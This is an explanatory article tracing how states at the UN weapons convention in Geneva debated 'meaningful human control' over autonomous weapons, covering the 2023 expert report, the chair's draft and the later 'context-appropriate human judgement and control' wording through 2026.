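# Human judgement and control in the 2023 UN expert report on autonomous weapons

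## The dispute over human control before 2023

In May 2023 a group of governmental experts meeting at the United Nations in Geneva adopted a short report on autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without a person approving each strike. No state present blocked the report. It treats "control" over such weapons as necessary for compliance with international law, but does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners and many governments had pressed for since 2013. It also does not use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a longer phrase that took shape in drafts from 2024 onwards.

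The 2023 report deliberately left the word "meaningful" out of its references to human control. By then, states had disagreed for ten years about whether "control" was the right word for the human role, what a person should control, and whether existing law already required such control.

### The forum and the law

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and landmines. Its parties took up the subject of autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal expert meetings over the next three years, and since 2017 have assigned it to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. Every party to the treaty may send one, and more than 70 did in 2022. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which advises states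 on the law of war, attends as an observer, as do campaign groups.

The mandate in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) requires the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", so a single state can block a sentence or a whole report. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a review for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin reports that in 2021 Russia and a handful of other states, India and Cuba in particular, opposed most of the draft, and the Belgian chair could only issue it as a personal summary.

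The GGE's full title refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Definitions of these often start from a US Defense Department directive of November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive covers weapons that, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Some weapons already in service come close to this definition. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft on their own while a person watches and can switch the system off.

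International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as to any other. Three of its duties come up constantly in the talks. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means calling off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions means taking feasible care to spare civilians, for instance by checking what the target is. Each duty requires assessing a particular situation, and the dispute is about how much of that assessment a person must make and how close to the moment of firing.

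### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper about British policy by Article 36. This British disarmament group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires legal review of new weapons. The group had already called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. *Killer Robots* made that ban part of a wider demand for a "positive obligation in international law" to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. As Horowitz and Scharre summarise the paper, such control required: adequate information about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

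The idea of "meaningful human control" spread quickly. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credited the organisation Article 36 with coining the term and noted that campaigners and some states had adopted it. At the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported a requirement of human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2016 campaigners were using the term to describe the weapons they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control".

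That left the question of what "meaningful" meant. The fullest early answer from the phrase's own supporters came in a briefing paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting by the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, managing partner of the organisation Article 36. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not have control in any sense worth the name. From there they worked out four elements:

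- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and a capacity for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes's most demanding claim is that human control must operate at the tactical level, with people exercising legal judgement over each attack. They infer this from IHL, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A general's approval of a campaign would not satisfy the requirement, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They wanted the requirement written down because the law does not say how large an "attack" can be. If a machine can hunt one class of target across a wide region for days, a state could call the whole operation a single attack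 and say that a person had authorised it. A duty merely to comply with IHL would not prevent this, because the state would be complying under its own broad reading of "attack".

The elements are looser than that claim suggests. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". Roff and Moyes acknowledged this. They used "meaningful" to mark work that negotiators still had to do, and said that deciding how much of each element is enough would be a political choice.

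Horowitz and Scharre approached meaningful human control from a military perspective and tested the idea against weapons that nobody objects to. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic campaign group, had proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that, by this standard, control has been missing since the catapult, because a stone cannot be recalled after launch. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. They still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot knows how the weapon behaves and makes a judgement about the specific engagement. They require informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the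 action is lawful, and a properly tested weapon used by trained people.

This gives "meaningful" a sense that armed forces could apply, but the word then adds rather little to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre noted a dispute over whether it should add more. One school sees meaningful human control as a design principle that helps users comply with IHL. The other, which they call maximalist, sees it as a further requirement, so that a weapon able to satisfy every existing rule would still be illegal without it. Advocates of a further requirement worry most about accountability, because if a weapon picks the wrong target through a malfunction, perhaps nobody is responsible. Horowitz and Scharre cite a case from 2003, when American Patriot air defences in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The split between the schools matters a great deal in a negotiation by consensus,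 because some delegations would read "meaningful human control" as a restatement of the law and others as a new prohibition.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the moral reasons and the facts that matter to the people who design and deploy it, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Roff and Moyes, who used the same phrase to mean control over each attack.

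### Judgement, involvement and limits

The United States had its own formula before the organisation Article 36 published its paper. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and again in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a US government white paper of August 2018, which explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every context. The word "judgment" is also deliberate. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

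American officials have argued in Geneva that judgement and control can exist without each other. An operator might control every function of a weapon but use little judgement, approving each strike by reflex. Someone who fires a missile that nobody can steer or recall may still have judged the situation carefully before launch. Roff and Moyes had used much the same example as the first, their button-presser, to show that control was absent. The two sides therefore agreed about which conduct was unacceptable but drew opposite conclusions about the wording. In practice, a duty to exercise judgement can be complete once the weapon is launched, while a duty of control raises the question of what anyone can still do about the weapon after that.

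The procedures around the American standard give it its substance. Horowitz and Scharre list those in the 2012 version, including realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, time limits on operation, clear steps for switching functions on and off, and operator training. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new edition revised the policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

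In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning systems that people can monitor and correct, but does not mention human judgement. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what safeguards would accompany any revision that limited commanders' ability to exercise such judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90 days ran out in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

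Britain chose a third term, "involvement". Its defence AI policy of June 2022 says it is unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, from the British campaign group UNA-UK, welcomed the admission that a limit was needed but complained that the policy lacked detail. The complaint is fair, since a person can be involved in a process without being able to change its result. But the policy also keeps the older phrase. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes it as saying that Britain seeks meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which makes control the aim and lets the circumstances determine how much involvement that requires.

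In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and, as Boulanin also notes, banning those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present, and requiring human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate in time. Most of these limits apply before the weapon is launched. A commander who knows that it will search two square kilometres of open sea for twenty minutes can predict the result far better than one who releases it over a city for a week. The ICRC did not put figures on any of the limits, so states would still have to agree on them, but they would be debating measurable quantities such as duration and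 area.

### What states had agreed by 2022

The whole GGE did not agree to any of these formulas, but it did agree to 11 guiding principles in 2019, two of which deal directly with the human role. Under one, "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines. This establishes who is responsible for a decision, but not how much that person must know or be able to do at the time, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop.

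The other principle concerns "human-machine interaction", which should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context. A state that wanted control over each attack could accept this wording, and so could one that thought careful design and testing were enough. The word "control" also appears in the principles in the phrase "responsible chain of human command and control", but this describes a military hierarchy and gives little indication of what a person can do to a weapon in flight.

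The GGE tried to go further in 2022, but its March session opened shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Delegations argued for two days about whether they could meet at all before the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, made the session informal. States' written proposals divided in much the same way as Horowitz and Scharre's two schools. Britain, Russia and a group led by the United States considered existing IHL sufficient and offered voluntary measures to support it. Others wanted new limits, and Chile and Mexico recommended constant human supervision. Despite these differences, Boulanin saw most states converging on a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

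In the first draft of the July report, Damico tried to explain what people must do to comply with IHL, in terms of human control or human judgement. Russia and Cuba, and to some extent India, objected to most of the text, and the adopted report omits the explanation. It says only that "humans responsible for the planning and conducting of attacks" must comply with IHL, and that states bear responsibility for their internationally wrongful acts. The first statement assumes that a human plans and conducts each attack, which critics of autonomous weapons doubted. It sets no minimum for what that human must decide, and the report's conclusions contain neither "human control" nor "human judgement". For future action, the report only lists the options that delegations had proposed, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures.

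The Stop Killer Robots campaign and several governments, including Chile's and Mexico's, took this as proof that the CCW could make no further progress. That October, Austria read a statement on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States. The states took care not to start a rival process. The GGE had recommended that its work "intensify", and the CCW's parties gave it ten more days of meetings, in March and May 2023.

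## What the 2023 report says about control

The GGE adopted its 2023 report on 20 May, at the end of two week-long sessions in which 88 parties to the CCW took part. The report's substantive conclusions, paragraphs 18 to 23, fit on one page of the UN's French edition, the *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). The word "control" occurs once in these paragraphs. The word "human" also occurs once, in a line about training operators. The phrases "human control", "human judgement" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" do not appear in the report.

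### The six paragraphs

The 2023 report does not legally bind states, but its choice of verbs matters because the GGE's mandate has it build on its earlier conclusions.

Paragraphs 18 to 20 are mostly preamble. States recall that no party to a war has an unlimited choice of weapons, and agree that international law and "relevant" ethical considerations should guide the group's future work. They add that any description of autonomous weapons should allow for future technology, but do not offer a description.

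Paragraph 21 states that international humanitarian law (IHL) continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that nobody may use them if they are "incapable of being used in compliance" with it. It also states that control over these weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", including distinction, proportionality and precautions. The English wording of this last point is from Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*.

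That last sentence, paragraph 21(c), makes control a means of obeying the law. It does not specify who must have control, which could be an operator, a commander or, because the word "human" is missing, a timer in the weapon's own software. The weapon systems must be controlled, but the sentence does not specify whether that means their targets, their movements or their effects. It also does not specify when control is needed. Drawing a boundary on a map before launch might be enough, or somebody might have to be able to call the weapon back. The French translation, "conserver le contrôle" (to retain control), suggests control that lasts through the operation, but the original English, "is needed", does not.

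Under paragraph 22, states "must" meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle. Where necessary, they "should" limit the types of target a system can engage, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and give its human operators appropriate training and instructions. Paragraph 23 repeats, almost word for word, the 2019 guiding principle on checking whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. It encourages states to share good practice on such reviews, voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

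### What the chair had proposed

Two weeks earlier, Damico, still the chair, had circulated a much fuller draft, dated 6 May and titled *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023).

| Subject | Chair's draft, 6 May | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Once activated, they identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention | None; any description should allow for future technology |
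| Ban on use | Must not be deployed or used if their effects cannot be anticipated and controlled as IHL requires in the circumstances | Must not be used if incapable of use in compliance with IHL |
| Limits on targets, time, area and scale | Development and deployment "must include possible measures, where appropriate" | States should impose them where necessary |
| Predictability and explainability | Measures to ensure both, under the same qualified "must" | Cut |
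| Human-machine interaction | Must be consistent with international law | Cut; a 2019 principle covers it |
| Ability to interrupt | Those responsible for use must be able, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control the system | Control is needed |
| Accountability | States should ensure it through command, design, training, laws and incident reporting | Training only; 2019 principles cover responsibility and command |
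| Risk assessment | Should address unintended engagements, bias and civilian harm | Cut; a 2019 principle covers it in general terms |

The change narrows the ban on use more than it appears to. For example, the user of a drone that finds military vehicles by their shape might be able to predict the results well enough over empty desert, but not over a town. The draft would have barred using the drone over the town. Paragraph 21(b) does not, because the drone can be used lawfully in some places. An attack on the town could still break the general rules of IHL, but the report no longer contains an agreed test for explaining why.

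On the limits, the adopted text says "should" where the draft said "must". The change weakens the text less than the two words suggest, because the draft had qualified "must" with "possible" and "where appropriate". One verb became firmer. The draft asked for measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the types of target, and the adopted text says only "limit". The adopted text also omits the draft's examples, which included self-destruct mechanisms and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

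The duty to be able to interrupt a weapon changed the most. The draft required those responsible for using the weapon to be able to stop or otherwise control the system or its functions. Boulanin traces the sentence in paragraph 21(c) to the negotiations over this duty. The adopted sentence still refers to the weapon systems, but no longer mentions the people responsible or stopping the weapon.

Some of what the group cut remains on record elsewhere. Paragraph 17 recalls the 11 guiding principles of 2019, which include human responsibility, human-machine interaction and risk assessment. The principles do not include predictability, explainability, the ability to interrupt or the reporting of incidents. Paragraph 17 also stresses the importance of the group's conclusions and recommendations, among them the conclusion in the GGE's 2019 report that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that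 the use of these weapons complies with international law. By May 2023, states had agreed by consensus that human judgement is essential and that control is needed, but in separate documents four years apart.

### The rival proposals

Much of the draft's language came from the United States and its allies. In March, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and Poland joined them before the May session. The phrase "control, limit, or otherwise affect" comes from that paper, as do the self-destruct mechanisms and the idea that a weapon's effects should be "capable of being anticipated and controlled".

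The seven states' articles would bar designing weapons to target civilians, and designing weapons whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm or would not be the responsibility of commanders and operators. They would let a soldier rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if the soldier does so in good faith and with due diligence. How much reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The articles mostly use "control" to mean limiting a weapon's effects, which designers can do in advance, and they do not require "human control". Under the final article, the text creates no new legal obligation.

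Other governments wanted new obligations. Argentina and 13 co-sponsors, including the Philippines, Kazakhstan and Sierra Leone, proposed a sixth protocol to the CCW, which would bind the states that joined it. Austria set out elements of "meaningful human control" and proposed prohibiting some weapons and regulating others. Palestine's paper proposed the same two tiers and added a ban on targeting people directly. Pakistan argued for a legal instrument containing prohibitions and regulations. Russia's paper described its own armed forces' concepts for developing and using weapons with AI.

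Most of these proposals had two tiers, and on a generous reading the American-led one did too. The organisation Article 36 warned at the time that the shared "two-tier" label could hide wide differences. Austria saw the second tier as a way to secure human control over weapons that remained legal, while the United States saw it as a way to explain existing duties.

The May session nevertheless opened with a show of unity. In *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023), Germany and the Philippines spoke for 52 states, including Austria, Mexico, Britain and the United States but not Russia, China, India or Israel. The 52 states called the chair's draft "a very good basis for discussion". They acknowledged that delegations used different terms, "like human judgement, control or involvement", and urged everyone to "dig beneath the labels of terminology".

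### How the draft came apart

The description of the weapons was dropped first. China found it unclear, and Russia said the group had not discussed the matter enough. Sri Lanka (2023) liked the functional approach but pointed to a gap in it. If an autonomous weapon is one that acts "without further human intervention", then any intervention might take a weapon outside the rules, even one that makes no difference to the machine's decision, such as that of Roff and Moyes's button-presser.

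States wanted to change the ban on use in opposite directions. More than a dozen, including Austria, Germany, Pakistan and Sweden, complained that the chair had left out ethics and human control, which he had done because they lacked support. Ecuador, Austria and Cuba wanted to outlaw weapons that are not predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The United States objected that IHL does not contain these terms, and Russia proposed deleting the whole sentence. The final report dropped the wording about anticipating and controlling effects, which the American-led group had supplied. It kept a shorter version of what the GGE had agreed in 2019, that a weapon must not be used if it is inherently indiscriminate or "otherwise incapable of being used" in accordance with IHL.

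The proposal to make predictability a design requirement also failed. Britain and the United States had both adopted similar principles for their own armed forces, but argued that they did not belong in a text based on IHL, and Russia and Israel agreed. Austria and Mexico replied that the CCW exists to develop the law further. Sri Lanka replied that IHL was written for weapons under human control, so the requirements would only clarify how it applies to weapons without it. SIPRI (2023) had found wide agreement that unpredictable effects make it harder to comply with IHL, but states still disagreed about whether unpredictability could justify a ban, partly because several argued that unpredictability depends on the context.

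Britain and the United States objected more narrowly to the duty to interrupt. They said that IHL does not require a person to be "in a position to interrupt" an attack, and that the draft would hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than other weapons. The comparison has some force, and Horowitz and Scharre had made the same point about the catapult. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a catapult stone, can select its target after launch. IHL also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, and a person who cannot communicate with the weapon cannot do that. Paragraph 21(c) leaves open whether the law therefore requires a means of communicating with it.

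The accountability measures were cut the most, leaving only training. Russia regarded these measures as matters for each state to decide, and India opposed a mechanism for investigating incidents.

### Who removed "human"

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), Stop Killer Robots said the chair's draft contained prohibitions "centred on human control", but that phrase is not in the draft of 6 May. It probably entered a revision during the week, because on 18 May Austria publicly regretted the removal of "human" before "control". Boulanin describes the removal as a concession made to keep any explicit reference to control.

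Boulanin does not name the delegation that objected. Much of the bargaining on the final text was also private. On Thursday evening the chair moved the talks into informal, unrecorded meetings, and on Friday, at Russia's request, he asked campaigners and the ICRC to leave.

The best candidate is the United States, though the evidence is circumstantial. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Mako and Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It describes the American objection to fixed standards of control as long-standing, and the draft articles of 2023 are consistent with that. The evidence against is the joint statement of October 2022, which the United States supported and which called for human beings to exert "appropriate control, judgment, and involvement"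 (Kimball, *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). So the United States could accept "control" when it was listed alongside "judgment", its preferred term, in a statement that nobody had to negotiate line by line.

Nobody can rule out Russia either, which opposed much of the draft.

### An empty report?

Campaigners criticised the report harshly. Stop Killer Robots called the ban on use "a meaningless tautology" and complained that the report recognises the need for control but contains nothing substantive about what control requires. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom wrote in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (2023) that the caveats "turn commitments into suggestions". Acheson also objected that a state whose own review finds a weapon unlawful need not give it up, and is only encouraged to share good practice. This objection is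 fair about development, which the ban does not cover, but goes too far about use, because paragraph 21(b) forbids using a weapon that can never be lawful.

The ICRC reached a similar conclusion about the ban but put it more calmly. Its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2023) said that the rule gives no guidance on which weapons would be incapable of lawful use, and so "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". The rule may also miss weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances, like the drone over the town. The ICRC viewed paragraph 22 more favourably. It called the limits on targets, duration, area and scale important and noted that military practice already generally reflects them. It also said the report's structure "could form the basis for new international rules" once states had filled in the details.

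Stop Killer Robots took the opposite view of the same paragraph, arguing that it may weaken existing law by leaving each state to decide whether any limits are needed. But a non-binding report cannot repeal a treaty duty, and the paragraph begins by restating that duty as a "must". Still, if a commander can comply with IHL only by confining a weapon to a small area for a short time, the law already requires those limits, and "should" understates the requirement. The ICRC's own wording was that users "must take these actions".

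Among scholars, Boulanin thought the conclusions were much slimmer than the chair had intended but "reflected the spirit of the two-tiered approach". A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), described the outcome as four sets of non-binding conclusions about complying with existing law. By that description, the result was close to what Washington had wanted from the GGE, although the group did not adopt the American-led articles.

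In *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), the organisation Article 36 called the limits the report's "only significant content". It argued that Russia, China, India and the United States conceded just enough to keep other states negotiating within the CCW, because a complete failure would have made negotiations outside it more likely. No delegation has confirmed this, but it fits several governments' longstanding threats to negotiate elsewhere.

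The criticism that the report is empty is fair when applied to the ban on use, which repeats a 2019 conclusion in shortened form. It is weaker against paragraph 22, which sets limits on targets, time and area that the 2019 principles lack and that an inspector or a court could in principle check. Paragraph 21(c) is harder to judge. States that had resisted the word "control" for years agreed by consensus, with Russia present, that the law cannot be upheld without control, but the wording they accepted rules out very little. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (2024) welcomed the group's convergence on "some level of control" but warned that without specifications states might resort to "nominal human control".

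Governments had left the phrase "meaningful human control" out of the report, but some soon returned to it. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2023, the African Group, Norway, the Philippines and a group of 36 states led by Costa Rica called for meaningful human control (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). China said that humans must always control autonomous weapons.

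In May the GGE had failed to agree on its next mandate. Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty, the chair had suggested developing "a single set of measures", and the United States thought the existing mandate was flexible enough. Critics of the GGE also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 1 November one of the Assembly's committees voted by 164 to 5 to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons. Russia and India voted against. The CCW's parties then settled on a compromise that gave the GGE 20 days of meetings over two years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

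## How "context-appropriate human judgement and control" took shape, 2024 to mid-2026

The mandate of November 2023 left open whether the GGE's elements would end up in a binding protocol or a political declaration. But it required the group to build on its earlier conclusions, so delegates kept returning to the 2019 conclusion that human judgement is essential and the 2023 conclusion that control is needed. The deadline was the CCW's review conference in November 2026, although the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025.

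Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. In July 2024 he circulated a draft set of elements, known as the rolling text, and revised it repeatedly over the next two years.

### The drafts

| Draft | Wording | Role in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | "Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Part of the definition of the weapons |
| November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Linked to compliance with the law; weapons operating without it prohibited |
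| 12 May 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Required, among other things, before a weapon's mission parameters can change |
| 18 December 2025 | The same | "Needed" for compliance; states "should" ensure it |

The July draft, which in den Bosch (2024) reproduced in his *Chair's summary*, described the human role in several ways. It defined autonomous weapons to include systems that need only "nominal human input after activation", and so work without context-appropriate human involvement and judgement. Sri Lanka had pointed out in 2023 that a token button-press might take a weapon outside the rules, and this definition closed that gap. Elsewhere the draft repeated the 2019 and 2023 sentences one after the other and prohibited weapons operating "without appropriate control or human judgement". Apart from a stock phrase about the chain of command, it never put "human"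 directly before "control".

At the August 2024 session, many delegations asked for that. Replacing "human judgement" with "human control" also had substantial support, but other delegations said that consensus extended only to "control" without an adjective. By the end of the week, the definition no longer referred to nominal input, because some states wanted to address it elsewhere.

In a briefing note, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, the organisation Article 36 called the link between human control and legal compliance "central to the whole 'rolling text'". The 8 November draft also prohibited states from employing weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

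In May 2025 the chair changed "human control and judgement" to "human judgement and control". Briefing states in New York, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he explained the term "context-appropriate" by saying that, for most delegations, the level of judgement and control required depends very much on context. He did not explain the new word order. South Korea had suggested "human judgment and control" in March, and this order puts "judgement", the Americans' preferred noun, first. It is also more ambiguous, because "human" plainly applied to control before but could now apply to judgement alone. The phrase could therefore mean human judgement plus control of any kind, which is all that the 2019 and 2023 sentences establish when read together.

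The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept the phrase but moved it from Box II, which restates existing law, to Box III, which contains rules specific to autonomous weapons. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair gave that difference between the boxes as his reason. Australia had asked in March to take the phrase out of Box II because it "is not an existing IHL norm", while Austria and Brazil had wanted to keep it there as a general principle. Keeping it in Box II would have been evidence that IHL already requires human control, which a state doesn't have to concede to accept the phrase in Box III as a rule for a new kind of weapon.

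The phrase had gained supporters since 2024 but had become somewhat weaker. The December text also has no separate prohibition on weapons that lack human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch asked the chair to add one, saying the principle mattered more than the choice of term.

The December text also kept a prohibition on using a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This is close to the test that the group had cut from the 2023 report, and it would again cover a drone that is safe to use over empty desert but not over a town.

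### What each word does

"Context-appropriate" makes the requirement vary with the situation. Britain had used the adjective for years in its own policy. Switzerland explained in March 2025 that the human role should change with the type of weapon, the environment and the possible presence of civilians. Austria, which preferred "meaningful", described accepting "context-appropriate" as a concession, since it implies that some situations call for less control. The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records that Russia asked what the adjective covered and which control would be appropriate to which context. This is a good objection, because the phrase sets no minimum. The organisation Article 36 replied that "meaningful" had always depended on context too, and that states could not ask for flexibility and also expect a precise standard.

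"Judgement" is included mainly to accommodate the United States, whose own directive centres on the word. India also preferred it, and thought "context-appropriate human judgement" broad enough to include command, control and oversight. Britain preferred "involvement", the term in its own policy, but could accept the phrase.

"Control" preserves the core of what campaigners had asked for. Pakistan argued for it most forcefully, saying that a commander's judgement has no effect if the commander cannot intervene or override the weapon. Brazil distinguished the two terms a little differently, treating judgement as subjective (what people in the chain of command decide) and control as objective (whether they can supervise the weapon and correct its mistakes).

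Russia agreed that control was the central idea and proposed the plain phrase "human control", which in its view already included judgement. This makes Russia less likely to have been responsible for deleting "human" in 2023. The American delegation reminded the other delegations that states had fought over the same point in 2023, and offered to reuse that year's sentence.

*Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) reports that most delegations in the room wanted to keep the phrase or something like it. Norway accepted it as a fair alternative to "meaningful human control", which it said carried a lot of baggage. The *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland states that by November 2025, 42 parties saw "growing convergence" around the concept and considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42 included France, Germany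 and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Britain.

### The measures in the December text

Box III says that states "should" ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control through five measures, "inter alia", so the list is open-ended:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations, and give due regard to ethics.
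- Ensure that those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
- Make timely deactivation possible, or build in a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
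- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The measure on effects requires the people responsible for using the weapon to control its effects. This fills the largest gap in the 2023 sentence, which did not specify who must have control. The wording on effects is close to that of the American-led draft articles.

The other measures allow more than they appear to. The July 2024 draft would have barred any change to mission parameters without human judgement and control, but the December text bars only "significant" changes. Observers complained about the qualifier in January 2026. The provision on deactivation lets a state use a self-destruct timer instead of a communications link, so no one has to be able to recall the weapon. This suits Britain and the United States, which in 2023 had opposed a duty to interrupt.

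The limit to "military objects" replaced a stricter one in the November 2024 draft, which referred to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. Some delegations had objected that an object's military character can change during combat, as when soldiers occupy a house. Read literally, the new wording also excludes targeting people, but it is only a recommendation, and campaigners continued to ask for an explicit ban on weapons that target them.

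### Does control have to be direct?

In March 2025 the chair asked delegations whether human control always means direct, real-time oversight, or whether it can sometimes be indirect, as with some weapons already in service. According to Human Rights Watch, his background paper that spring implies that a "kill switch" is direct control and that parameters fixed in advance are indirect control. In New York the chair gave the extreme case of an operator who only takes a device out of its box before use. He said this would "probably not" count as human intervention, but that states would have to decide where to draw the line.

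Human Rights Watch agreed that absolute control is unnecessary, but thought that the direct-indirect distinction left out time, the factor that matters. A kill switch does little good if the operator has two seconds to use it. Preset parameters become less reliable as time passes, because a proportionality assessment depends on who is near the target when the attack happens. Human Rights Watch therefore argued that control should take place "at the time of attack, not long before".

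The group also reversed the chair's question about context, arguing that the level of human control available should determine where a weapon may be used. It recalled that defenders of cluster munitions had said these weapons would be safe against tanks in a desert, and that states then repeatedly used them in towns. This is a strong argument about misuse, but it is about whether states should own the weapon at all, and no definition of control could answer it.

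In its March reply to the chair, the ICRC had already argued that a weapon under direct control at all times would no longer be autonomous, so the control must be over the weapon's effects. It said states can secure this by banning weapons whose effects nobody can control and by restricting where and how they use the rest. The organisation Article 36 took a similar view, and saw no need for control over every step in a weapon's functioning. Its main criticisms of the November 2024 draft were that the text did not clearly require users to understand the system and its likely effects in the place where they were using it, and that it contained too little on weapons that target people.

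Eleven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, submitted a joint working paper on the "human element", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The sponsors' preferred wording differed. Finland preferred "involvement" and accepted "control" only with "context-appropriate" in front of it, while Germany spoke of a "framework of human control". In the March debate, Norway gave the fullest explanation of what the compromise could mean. It said that the user needs real influence over what the weapon does, and that the people with that influence must exercise judgement about the context, which software may support, instead of pressing buttons when prompted. Norway did not specify when the user must be able to exert this influence, so it left the chair's question about timing open.

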